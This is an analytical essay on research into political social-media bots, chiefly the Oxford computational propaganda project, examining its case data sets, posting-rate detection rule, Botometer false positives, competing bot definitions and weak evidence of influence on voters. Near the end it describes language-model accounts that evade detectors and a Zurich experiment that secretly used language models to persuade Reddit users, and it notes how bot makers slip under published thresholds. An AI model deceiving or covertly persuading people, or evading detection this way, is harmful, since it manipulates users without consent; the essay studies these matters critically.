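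To test whether a condition is enough to produce an outcome, researchers calculate a consistency score. If x is a case's membership in the condition and y its membership in the outcome, then:

consistency = sum of min(x, y) ÷ sum of x

The score is 1 when every case belongs to the outcome at least as much as to the condition. In this example of four invented campaigns, the condition is "state-run" and the outcome is "disrupted the opposition's conversation".

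| Invented campaign | State-run (x) | Disrupted the conversation (y) | min(x, y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Sum | 2.4 | | 1.9 |

The consistency is 1.9 ÷ 2.4, or about 0.79. Researchers often want at least 0.75 or 0.8 before they call a condition sufficient, so the result is borderline. Campaign C causes most of the shortfall, because it was mainly state-run and disrupted very little. Campaign D doesn't lower the score, because it was hardly state-run and the claim that state-run campaigns cause disruption allows for other causes.

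Suppose no journalist noticed campaign C because it had so little effect. Without C, the sums are 1.7 and 1.8, and the consistency rises to 0.94. State-run campaigns then look reliably disruptive only because the one that failed is missing from the data.

Howard's rules for the data set made this error likely. An incident qualified only if it had "an observable impact on some political conversation", which would have excluded Murthy and colleagues' bots, since they earned no retweets. Yet Howard also praised fuzzy-set analysis because it uses "all real-world cases, successful or otherwise", and he expected to learn from the failures. The two statements are compatible if a failure means a campaign that people noticed but that missed its goal, such as a botnet that flooded a hashtag without stopping the protest. Such data could help explain why some noticeable campaigns succeed and others don't,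 but they can't show how often bots have no effect, and an average effect calculated from them would probably be too high.

The same difficulty affects Howard's hypothesis that bot activity peaks at elections. He listed 25 elections in Europe and neighbouring countries between 2015 and 2018 as the most likely times for these peaks and planned to collect data around them. But reporters also look harder for manipulation during elections, so a data set built from their stories would show peaks even if bots were equally active all year. A better test would be to choose the hashtags and dates in advance, include quiet periods, and record when there was no bot activity.

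### The event data set

Abokhodair and colleagues reported that by 2015 the team had collected "more than 68 cases". The team used a sample of these to develop a codebook with seven categories: the botnet's name, its description, the domain it affected, the target country, the target organisation, the suspected deployer and the deployer's goal. Three people coded each case, for a total of 174 codings. That works out at 58 cases, so either the team had not yet coded about ten of the cases it had collected or one of the numbers is wrong.

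Later that year Woolley presented the data set at a conference in Phoenix. In his notes on the talk, *Understanding the Uses of Political Bots*, Bruns (2015) wrote that it covered about 100 cases across 40 countries. Woolley (2016) published the analysis, *Automating Power*, in the journal *First Monday* in April 2016. He coded media reports for how people used the bots, what the bots could do, and their history. He found that people used bots to boost follower numbers, which was already familiar, and to flood news streams with spam during elections, crises and conflicts.

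This gave researchers a useful catalogue of tactics from far more countries than earlier case studies had covered. But it could show little about impact. None of the seven categories in the 2015 codebook measures how much a campaign achieved. The closest, "domain impacted", seems to mean the area of life affected. A fuzzy-set analysis of effects would have needed another column for the outcome.

Woolley and Howard also don't list fuzzy-set analysis or the crowd-fed detector among the methods in their 2017 overview of the country studies. They refer instead to a "formal threshold" for counting an account as a bot, based on how often it posted. The project did carry out one part of the detector plan early on. By 2015, anyone could report a political bot through a tool on its website.

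### Nine countries

The 2017 country studies were the project's broadest attempt to combine interviews with large data sets. Woolley and Howard chose 12 researchers who knew the languages and politics of nine countries and could interview people there when needed. For each country, the researchers investigated whether computational propaganda was present, what forms it took, and how it affected public life. Only four of the nine countries were in Europe, although the grant's title referred to "Political Discourse in Europe".

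| Country | Main data | Interviews | Main finding in the overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | about 362,000 tweets, 2017 | 10 | bots were active in the 2014 election and during the president's impeachment |
| Canada | 3 million tweets, 2015 | 10 | parties used bots, but some bots served the public |
| China | 1.2 million tweets and 1.5 million Weibo comments | 2 | botnets on Twitter attacked the government; manipulation on Weibo was not automated |
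| Germany | about 276,000 tweets, 2017 | 13 | bots played a marginal role, but misinformation was substantial |
| Poland | about 50,000 tweets, 2017 | 10 | firms ran fake accounts; a few right-wing accounts wrote 20% of political tweets |
| Russia | 14 million tweets, 2014–2015 | 0 | highly automated accounts surrounded political discussion |
| Taiwan | about 49,500 comments and replies, 2016, and 1,396 tweets, 2017 | 10 | people and bots together attacked the president |
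| Ukraine | a sample of views on the shooting down of flight MH17 | 0 | Russian, nationalist and civil-society botnets competed |
| United States | 17 million tweets, 2016 | 15 | bots reached influential positions in retweet networks |

The overview gives a total of 65 interviews, but the country figures add up to 70. Woolley and Howard don't explain the difference.

The researchers' main general finding was that the most powerful campaigns combine bots and people. This makes sense, since software can supply volume while people answer opponents and adapt the message to events. But the researchers had no common measure of a campaign's power, so "most powerful" is a judgement drawn from the cases.

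The data were also hard to compare because they came from different years and platforms, and the national collections ranged from 1,396 to 17 million tweets. In Brazil the researchers collected tweets in 2017, after the main events they describe, so those findings must rest on the interviews and other sources. In Russia and Ukraine they had no interviews and had to infer the propagandists' intentions from posts and published accounts. Howard told Laursen, in *How Bots Win Friends and Influence People*, that he wanted enough systematic evidence for "safe, if not conservative, generalizations". The studies can support the claim that organised manipulation happens under very different kinds of government, but they can't show how common it is because the nine countries weren't chosen as a representative sample.

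The project released the studies quickly by publishing them as working papers before peer review, as Howard had promised. But Woolley and Howard report that political actors were already changing their automation in response to the team's research. If so, each account of how the team found bots also helped bot makers avoid detection, and later counts would have missed more bots.

### Fieldwork in the 2016 US campaign

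Woolley's study of the 2016 presidential election was network ethnography on a smaller scale. From February until after the vote in November, he followed the campaigns in person and online and interviewed more than 40 people. He recorded the interviews unless people objected, gave everyone a pseudonym, and wrote a memo on the themes of each conversation. In his doctoral dissertation, *Manufacturing Consensus*, Woolley (2018) sorts the bot users into three groups: campaigns, journalists, and "digital constituents", his term for politically active citizens.

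He started as a volunteer to meet people who understood digital strategy. He knocked on doors in New York for Bernie Sanders and made calls in Detroit for Hillary Clinton. Staff at Donald Trump's headquarters turned him away twice, but he spoke to consultants who had worked for Trump. At a sparsely attended meeting in a New York technology shop, Cambridge Analytica, then a little-known firm working for Ted Cruz, explained its "behavioral analytics". The firm later worked for Trump and became notorious for its use of personal data.

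Woolley also followed suspicious accounts and saved screenshots of them before they vanished. One of these, @DyanNations, posted pro-Trump messages, Russian memes and advertisements for fake followers. Patrick Ruffini, a conservative strategist, had alleged that it was one of several hundred accounts attacking Cruz. Wherever he could, Woolley compared what a bot did with what its maker had intended. But he admits that researchers often can't find the person behind a bot, and then they can't trace the link between person and bot that network ethnography is meant to reveal.

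The interviews revealed details that the researchers could not have learned from tweets alone. A retired software engineer whom Woolley calls Olaf said he ran several thousand political accounts on Twitter because he hoped to become famous enough to be a television pundit. He showed Woolley several of them, some with more than a million tweets. Most of the other citizens who made bots ran ten to two hundred accounts. Woolley concluded that bots had "democratized" propaganda, because people without a party or company behind them could now amplify their views.

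Other makers explained why they didn't try to make some bots look human. They gave these accounts no photograph or biography and had them repeat a hashtag until Twitter's algorithm listed it as a trend, hoping that reporters would then write about it. A researcher looking only for bots that convincingly imitated people would miss these. Some of the more advanced makers said they wanted to confuse voters more than to persuade them, because confusion helped whoever was loudest.

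Woolley says his sample can't support general claims about bot users or prove that bots affected voters. He asked bot makers what they believed their bots had achieved, and many had reasons to exaggerate. Woolley and Guilbeault found in *Computational Propaganda in the United States of America* (2017) that strategists often didn't know whether their bots had changed what anyone read.

They therefore added an analysis of 17 million tweets. They mapped who retweeted whom, then removed the less connected accounts layer by layer to see which remained in the dense core. They also looked for accounts that linked otherwise separate groups. Bots appeared in both positions, and people had retweeted them. This partly answers Howard's question about when people start passing on a bot's message. It doesn't show that the message changed anyone's mind, since people often retweet what they already believe.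 The result also depends on whether the researchers classified the bots correctly.

### The cyber-troops inventories

From 2017 Samantha Bradshaw and Howard also published yearly inventories of "cyber troops", which covered hired commenters as well as bots and were organized by country rather than by bot campaign. The number of countries listed rose from 28 to 70, with 48 in the 2018 inventory. According to the news site Common Dreams (2018), the researchers found evidence that political parties in 30 of those 48 countries had used computational propaganda during elections or referendums.

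The inventories showed policymakers that the practice reached well beyond Russia and China. They are less reliable as a measure of growth. A country joins the list once researchers find evidence of an organised effort, so the total can rise because manipulation spreads or because more journalists and academics look for it. After the 2016 US election, many more people were looking. Bradshaw and Howard warned that their data might not be comprehensive, according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The totals also count a small team the same as a large military operation.

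### What Woolley and Howard did next

Woolley has kept interviewing the people who build and buy political technology, recently about generative AI, software that produces text, images or speech. *Political Machines* (Martin, Jackson and colleagues, 2024), which he wrote with three others, examines its use in American campaigns. The team interviewed three vendors of political AI tools, four Republican and eight Democratic consultants, a candidate, a digital organiser, and four specialists in law, technology, extremism and online safety, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Are Political Campaigners in the US Using Generative AI*.

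The interviews took place in the first months of 2024, so they covered plans and early experiments, not effects on the November vote. Jackson and Martin (2024), who helped write the report, suggested in *Forget Deepfakes* that the technology's greatest political impact might come from monitoring what people say online, which they called its ability to "listen". Such monitoring would fit Woolley and Howard's 2016 definition of computational propaganda, which emphasizes big data, better than the 2017 wording about distributing misleading information. Woolley has since moved to the University of Pittsburgh, where he holds a chair in disinformation studies. Podrocket's *Three Perspectives on Generative AI and Elections* credits him as an author of another set of studies on generative AI and elections.

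Howard turned from collecting data to assessing other people's research. In 2023 he co-founded the International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific body modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Its members review published research on threats such as online misinformation and on how well proposed remedies work.

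## How did the project identify bots, and have its counts held up?

The Oxford project's best-known bot numbers come from a rule based on posting volume. The researchers collected tweets containing chosen hashtags, counted how many each account had posted, and classed accounts with about 50 or more a day as highly automated. The rule takes little effort to apply and is easy for others to repeat, but some people post a lot without automation. Some of the project's headline figures come from other methods.

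### The Brexit study

Howard and Kollanyi (2016), in *Bots, #StrongerIn, and #Brexit*, collected about 1.5 million tweets from 313,832 accounts between 5 and 12 June 2016, shortly before Britain's referendum on leaving the European Union. They defined "heavy automation" as "accounts that post at least 50 times a day", which they took to mean 350 or more tweets over the collection period. They admitted that very active people might post this often, especially by retweeting, and that some bots might lie dormant.

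The best-remembered finding is that less than 1% of the accounts produced almost a third of the messages. A third of 1.5 million tweets is 500,000, and 1% of the accounts is about 3,100, which works out at about 160 tweets per account over eight days, or 20 a day. A keen person with a phone could easily manage that, so these accounts need not have been automated.

The exact figures give a higher average but don't change the conclusion. Fewer than 2,000 accounts tweeted 100 times or more, and together they posted 32% of the total. They therefore averaged at least 240 tweets each, or 30 a day, though 13 a day was enough to put an account in this group. Howard and Kollanyi wrote that most of these accounts were not bots. But they listed the statistic in their abstract as one of three findings about the role of political bots, and Woolley and Howard repeated it in their 2017 overview without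 the caveat.

The accounts that met the 50-a-day rule posted 14% of the tweets the study sorted by hashtag. Each posted at least 350 tweets, so there can't have been many more than 500 such accounts. They produced 15.1% of the tweets that used only Remain hashtags and 14.7% of those that used only Leave hashtags, so the two sides relied on heavy posters almost equally. Leave had more tweets from these accounts because it had more tweets overall.

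Concentration shows that a few accounts can produce much of a hashtag's traffic, which matters if journalists or voters read the hashtag as public opinion. To judge whether people or programs ran those accounts, which concentration can't show, Howard and Kollanyi looked closely at the ten most active and judged seven of them almost certainly bots. The most active account on each side, @ivoteLeave and @ivotestay, only retweeted. The top 100 accounts averaged more than 1,200 tweets each, about 150 a day, so automation is a reasonable guess for many of them. It is a much weaker guess for accounts near the cut-off, where Howard and Kollanyi report no such check.

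Accounts that openly identified themselves as bots posted only 1,531 tweets, or about 0.1% of the total. (The authors give 0.8%, apparently because they added up the percentages for the separate hashtag groups.)

### The American and Russian figures

*Bots and Automation over Twitter during the U.S. Election* (Kollanyi, Howard and Woolley, 2016) applied a stricter version of the rule to the 2016 presidential election, counting an account as highly automated only if it posted 50 times a day using an election hashtag. Just 0.11% of accounts did so, but they posted 17.9% of the tweets. Highly automated pro-Trump activity exceeded pro-Clinton activity by four to one at the first debate and five to one on election day.

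Kollanyi and colleagues called the automation deliberate and strategic, partly because programmers "disabled activities after Election Day". The timing is weak evidence for this, because people also stop using an election hashtag when the election is over.

The 2017 overview gives different figures for the United States, based on 17 million tweets by 1.8 million accounts. Bots made up over 10% of "the sample", but Woolley and Howard don't specify whether that means tweets or accounts. If it means accounts, the share is about 90 times the 0.11% in the earlier memo, so the two studies must have counted different things. The overview also found that the botnet around Trump hashtags was three times the size of the one around Clinton hashtags. This ratio is hard to compare with the five-to-one ratio, which describes the volume of posts rather than the size of networks. For both ratios, hashtags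 are an imperfect guide to which side an account supported, because pro-Trump programmers also used pro-Clinton hashtags.

Woolley and Howard wrote that highly automated accounts managed "some 45 percent of Twitter activity" in Russia. *The Washington Post*, in a passage quoted in *Political Bots*, described the same result as 45% of 1.3 million accounts that regularly tweeted about politics. The *Post*'s version is a share of accounts rather than of activity, and it covers only the political part of Russian Twitter.

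This number doesn't seem to depend on the 50-a-day rule. Sanovich, who wrote the country study *Computational Propaganda in Russia* (2017), belonged to a New York University team with its own method. According to Washington Square News' *NYU Researchers Make Breakthrough in Russian Bot Detection* (2018), the team recruited more than 50 Russian undergraduates, who spent 15 weeks analysing political posts from 2014 and 2015. The team found that bots wrote over half of Russian-language political tweets on any given day, and up to 80% on some days. Careful human coding is a better way to identify bots than a posting rate, although coders can also mistake dull or repetitive people for bots.

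| Data | What put an account in the count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Brexit, June 2016 | 100 or more tweets in the period | under 1% of accounts, 32% of tweets |
| Brexit, June 2016 | 50 or more tweets a day | 14% of tweets |
| US election, 2016 | 50 or more tweets a day with an election hashtag | 0.11% of accounts, 17.9% of tweets |
| Russian politics, 2014–2015 | apparently a method based on human coding | 45% of accounts |

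### Prolific people and quiet bots

Michael Kreil (2019), a German data journalist, tested the 50-a-day rule on people and organisations whose identity Twitter had verified. Of 306,954 verified accounts, 4,475 (1.46%) averaged at least 50 tweets a day over nine days in November 2018, and they wrote 30.7% of the group's tweets. The writer Cory Doctorow averaged 142 tweets a day, and Johannes Kahrs, a member of the German parliament, posted up to 300.

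Kreil pointed out that the rule flags more "social bots" among verified users than among people tweeting about the US election. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because he counted every tweet, while Kollanyi and colleagues counted only those with election hashtags. Many news outlets also automate their verified accounts, so some of the 4,475 that the rule flagged probably were highly automated. But his figures do weaken the case for inferring bots from the fact that a few accounts write a large share of the tweets. About 1% of verified accounts wrote about a third of the tweets in his data, which is nearly the same pattern as in the Brexit data, and nobody thinks a botnet produced it among verified accounts.

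The problem is worse in the American memo because the rule flagged so few accounts, about one in 900. If one ordinary user in 1,000 cared enough about the election to tweet 50 times a day, nearly all the flagged accounts could belong to people. Checking a few hundred of them by hand would have done much to settle how many were bots.

*Reporting on a new age of digital astroturfing*, a guide from First Draft, which helped journalists deal with misinformation, offers a sensible defence of the rule. To create a lot of chatter, a campaign must have either a few accounts post a lot or many accounts post a little, and the second option costs much more. Posting rate is therefore a good place to start looking, even though the rule sometimes flags prolific journalists. This supports using the rule to choose accounts for inspection, but not publishing the result as a count of bots.

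The rule also misses bots that post slowly. Woolley and Howard themselves reported in 2017 that several active bot networks fell below their threshold. They also described large numbers of "sleeper bots", accounts that had tweeted only a few times but had other signs of automation. So the rule makes errors in both directions, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

Bradshaw offered another defence in First Draft's *The not-so-simple science of social media 'bots'*, arguing that varied and changing measures help researchers because manipulators can get around a clear standard. She is right about that, since a bot maker can get around a published limit of 50 just by setting the program to 49. But changing the measures also makes it impossible to tell whether bots have become more common or researchers have started counting differently.

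### Would better software have helped?

Many other researchers used Botometer, a program from Indiana University that scored Twitter accounts on more than 1,000 features. This was more sophisticated than judging accounts by their posting rate, but Botometer had a problem with false positives (human accounts classed as bots).

Even a fairly accurate detector can produce a bad count. Suppose 10,000 accounts use a hashtag and 200 of them are bots. The detector catches 80% of the bots and wrongly flags 5% of the people.

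- Bots flagged: 80% of 200 = 160
- People flagged: 5% of 9,800 = 490
- Share of flagged accounts that are bots: 160 ÷ (160 + 490) = about 25%

The researcher would report that 6.5% of the accounts were bots, when only 2% are. Even with no bots at all, the same detector would flag 5% of accounts. The rarer bots are, the larger the share of flagged accounts that belong to people.

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, measured Botometer's errors on real accounts. They ran the program every day for three months on 4,134 accounts, including politicians and openly labelled bots, and reweighted the data as if 15% of Twitter accounts were bots. At a strict cut-off that an earlier German study had used, 41% of the flagged accounts belonged to people, and the program missed about 80% of the bots. When they tested it on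 German politicians and a set of mostly English-language bots, 76% of the flagged accounts belonged to people. The scores also drifted, and 27% of one group of known bots crossed the cut-off during the three months.

Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, inspected flagged accounts by hand. They first repeated a study of the followers of German political parties. The original researchers had found up to 9.9% bots in 2017, but the same Botometer cut-off gave 51.8% in 2019. Gallwitz and Kreil examined 109 of the flagged accounts and judged that none was a bot. They then checked 121 flagged accounts from a study of tweets about vaccines. They found that 116 belonged to people or organisations and showed no sign of automation, while the other five were automated but harmless. The flagged accounts included a paediatrician in California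 and the World Association for Medical Law.

Gallwitz and Kreil concluded that the whole field was "fundamentally flawed" and that they had yet to see one credible example of a malicious social bot. Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023) replied in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* that the two had investigated a single detector and then condemned every method. They also accused the pair of changing their criteria, for example by labelling accounts that automatically post news headlines as human. Other studies had led platforms to remove malicious accounts, or had matched removals that the platforms made independently.

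Cresci and colleagues are right that the sweeping conclusion doesn't follow. But some of them helped build Botometer, and they don't offer a competing error rate for the two studies that Gallwitz and Kreil checked. The hand checks remain strong evidence against those two counts, but they are only indirect evidence about Oxford's numbers, because Gallwitz and Kreil mention the 50-a-day rule in passing and don't test it. The two methods also make opposite mistakes, since Botometer often flagged people who had hardly ever tweeted, and a posting-rate rule would not have flagged them.

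This weakness also casts doubt on some evidence for quiet bots. Bruno, Lambiotte and Saracco (2021), in *Brexit and Bots*, used Botometer on more than 10 million tweets from around the 2019 British election. The share of bots rose from about 2% to 11% on election day, and the new accounts tweeted less than the bots already present. If the new accounts were bots, the Oxford rule would probably have missed most of them. But an election also attracts people who seldom tweet, and Botometer tended to misclassify such people as bots.

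### Different things called bots

Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Gorwa and Guilbeault's typology in *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* separates several things that share the name:

- **Crawlers** index or copy web pages and don't talk to anyone.
- **Chatbots** hold a conversation, usually without hiding that they are software.
- **Spambots** were originally hijacked computers that sent junk mail, though researchers later used the word for spam accounts too.
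- **Social bots** run accounts on social media.
- **Sockpuppets** are false identities that people operate by hand.
- **Cyborgs** mix human and automated control, in proportions that nobody has settled.

Gorwa and Guilbeault suggest asking three questions about any bot: how it works, what it does, and what someone uses it for. Studies often differ in which of these they use to define a bot. Cresci and colleagues count any account that is wholly or partly automated, so their definition depends only on the first question. Gallwitz and Kreil also require the account to pose as a person and its operator to have a malicious aim, so their definition depends on all three. The Oxford rule uses an account's pace of posting to infer automation, so it doesn't address any of the three questions directly.

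One of the accounts from the vaccine study belonged to a hospital doctor who used a commercial service to tweet about hospital matters. The account is a bot under Cresci and colleagues' definition but not a social bot under Gallwitz and Kreil's. Whether it is a bot under the Oxford rule depends on how often the service posted. Each answer is correct under its own definition, so percentages based on different definitions are hard to compare.

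Howard and Kollanyi wrote in the Brexit memo that bots made up over 60% of all online traffic. That figure, like the similar one in the special section, refers mostly to crawlers.

### Did the bots change anyone's mind?

Even a perfect count of bots would measure their activity, not their influence. To show that bots persuaded people, researchers need to know who saw the messages and how those people's views or votes compare with those of similar people who didn't.

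Bruno and colleagues' data give a rough idea of the bots' reach, though their bot labels may be unreliable. Less than 1% of ordinary users' retweets were of accounts classed as bots. The bots mostly retweeted genuine users, which may have made those users look more popular.

According to Kreil, economists at Swansea and Berkeley estimated that bots added 1.76 percentage points to the Leave vote and 3.23 points to Trump's. They relied on a correlation between political tweets and election results. Kreil gives the obvious alternative explanation that places with more Trump voters also produce more pro-Trump tweets.

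Gregory Eady and colleagues used a stronger design in a 2023 *Nature Communications* study of Russia's Internet Research Agency, the organisation behind many fake American accounts in 2016. They surveyed about 1,500 American Twitter users more than once during the election campaign and linked the answers to the posts in each person's feed. One per cent of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure to the agency's accounts, and those who saw the most were strong Republicans. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. This makes a large direct effect on voters from those accounts unlikely. The study can't rule out small effects or effects through news coverage, because it wasn't an experiment and covered one foreign campaign on one platform.

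In their 2018 book *Network Propaganda*, Yochai Benkler, Robert Faris and Hal Roberts reached a compatible conclusion by a different method, mapping links and shares among millions of news stories. They blamed the closed structure of right-wing American media more than bots or Russian trolls. Their maps show how stories travelled but not what persuaded individual voters.

Howard and Woolley's statements about the influence of bots vary a good deal. Howard and Kollanyi wrote in 2016 that it was "difficult to say" what influence bots had on public sentiment, but they also warned that bots increased the risk of "massive cascades of misinformation" just before the vote. A year later, Woolley and Howard called computational propaganda "one of the most powerful tools against democracy" and wrote that their case studies demonstrated its "very concrete consequences". The case studies show harassment,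 flooded hashtags and fake popularity, which harm people trying to hold a conversation, but they don't show that anyone changed their vote. In the 2025 revision of their paper, Cresci and colleagues still found no conclusive evidence about how effectively bots influence users.

Woolley said in 2020 that his focus had moved from political bots to more personal forms of persuasion. That year he and colleagues at the University of Texas published research on campaigns that paid minor social media influencers to promote political messages. Bot detectors would correctly leave these influencers unflagged, since they are real people with real followers and may post only a few times a week.

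### Language models and the loss of data

A posting-rate rule is much less useful against accounts run by language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Older bots mostly repeated or retweeted material, so they had to post a lot to have an effect. A language model can write a different reply to each person at a human pace. Cresci and colleagues report that such accounts already evade current detectors.

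An experiment revealed in 2025 shows how far below the threshold bots can stay. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used language models to argue with people on a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their views. Their accounts posted more than 1,700 comments over about four months. That would average about 14 a day for a single account, and the researchers used several. After protests about the lack of consent, they decided not to publish the results.

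Language models also weaken First Draft's defence of the rule. Running many accounts that each post a little used to be expensive, partly because someone had to write enough varied text to make them believable. Software can now write that text for very little money. Operators still have the expense of obtaining accounts and keeping the platform from closing them, but they have less reason to rely on a few hyperactive accounts. Before language models were common, Cresci had already told First Draft that researchers could no longer judge accounts one at a time and had to look for suspicious similarities within groups. Varied text removes one of those similarities, but shared timing and patterns of who follows or promotes whom may still reveal a network.

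Researchers need a lot of data to find such patterns, and they now have less. Twitter, since renamed X, ended free access for researchers in 2023. Reddit also restricted access, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for following public posts on Facebook and Instagram. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to give researchers data on reasonable request, but Cresci and colleagues describe the resulting programmes as limited and the application process as opaque.

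A posting-rate rule works poorly with partial data, because it needs a nearly complete record of what each account posts. A researcher who sees a random tenth of the posts will count about six a day from an account that posts 60, and will treat it as normal. Lowering the cut-off to five would correct for this on average, but many more accounts would then be misclassified by chance. Even in 2016, Twitter's free stream supplied at most 1% of all public tweets at any moment, so Howard and Kollanyi may have missed posts at busy times. Bot operators have lost much less than researchers, since they can run accounts through ordinary phones without the data connections that researchers used.
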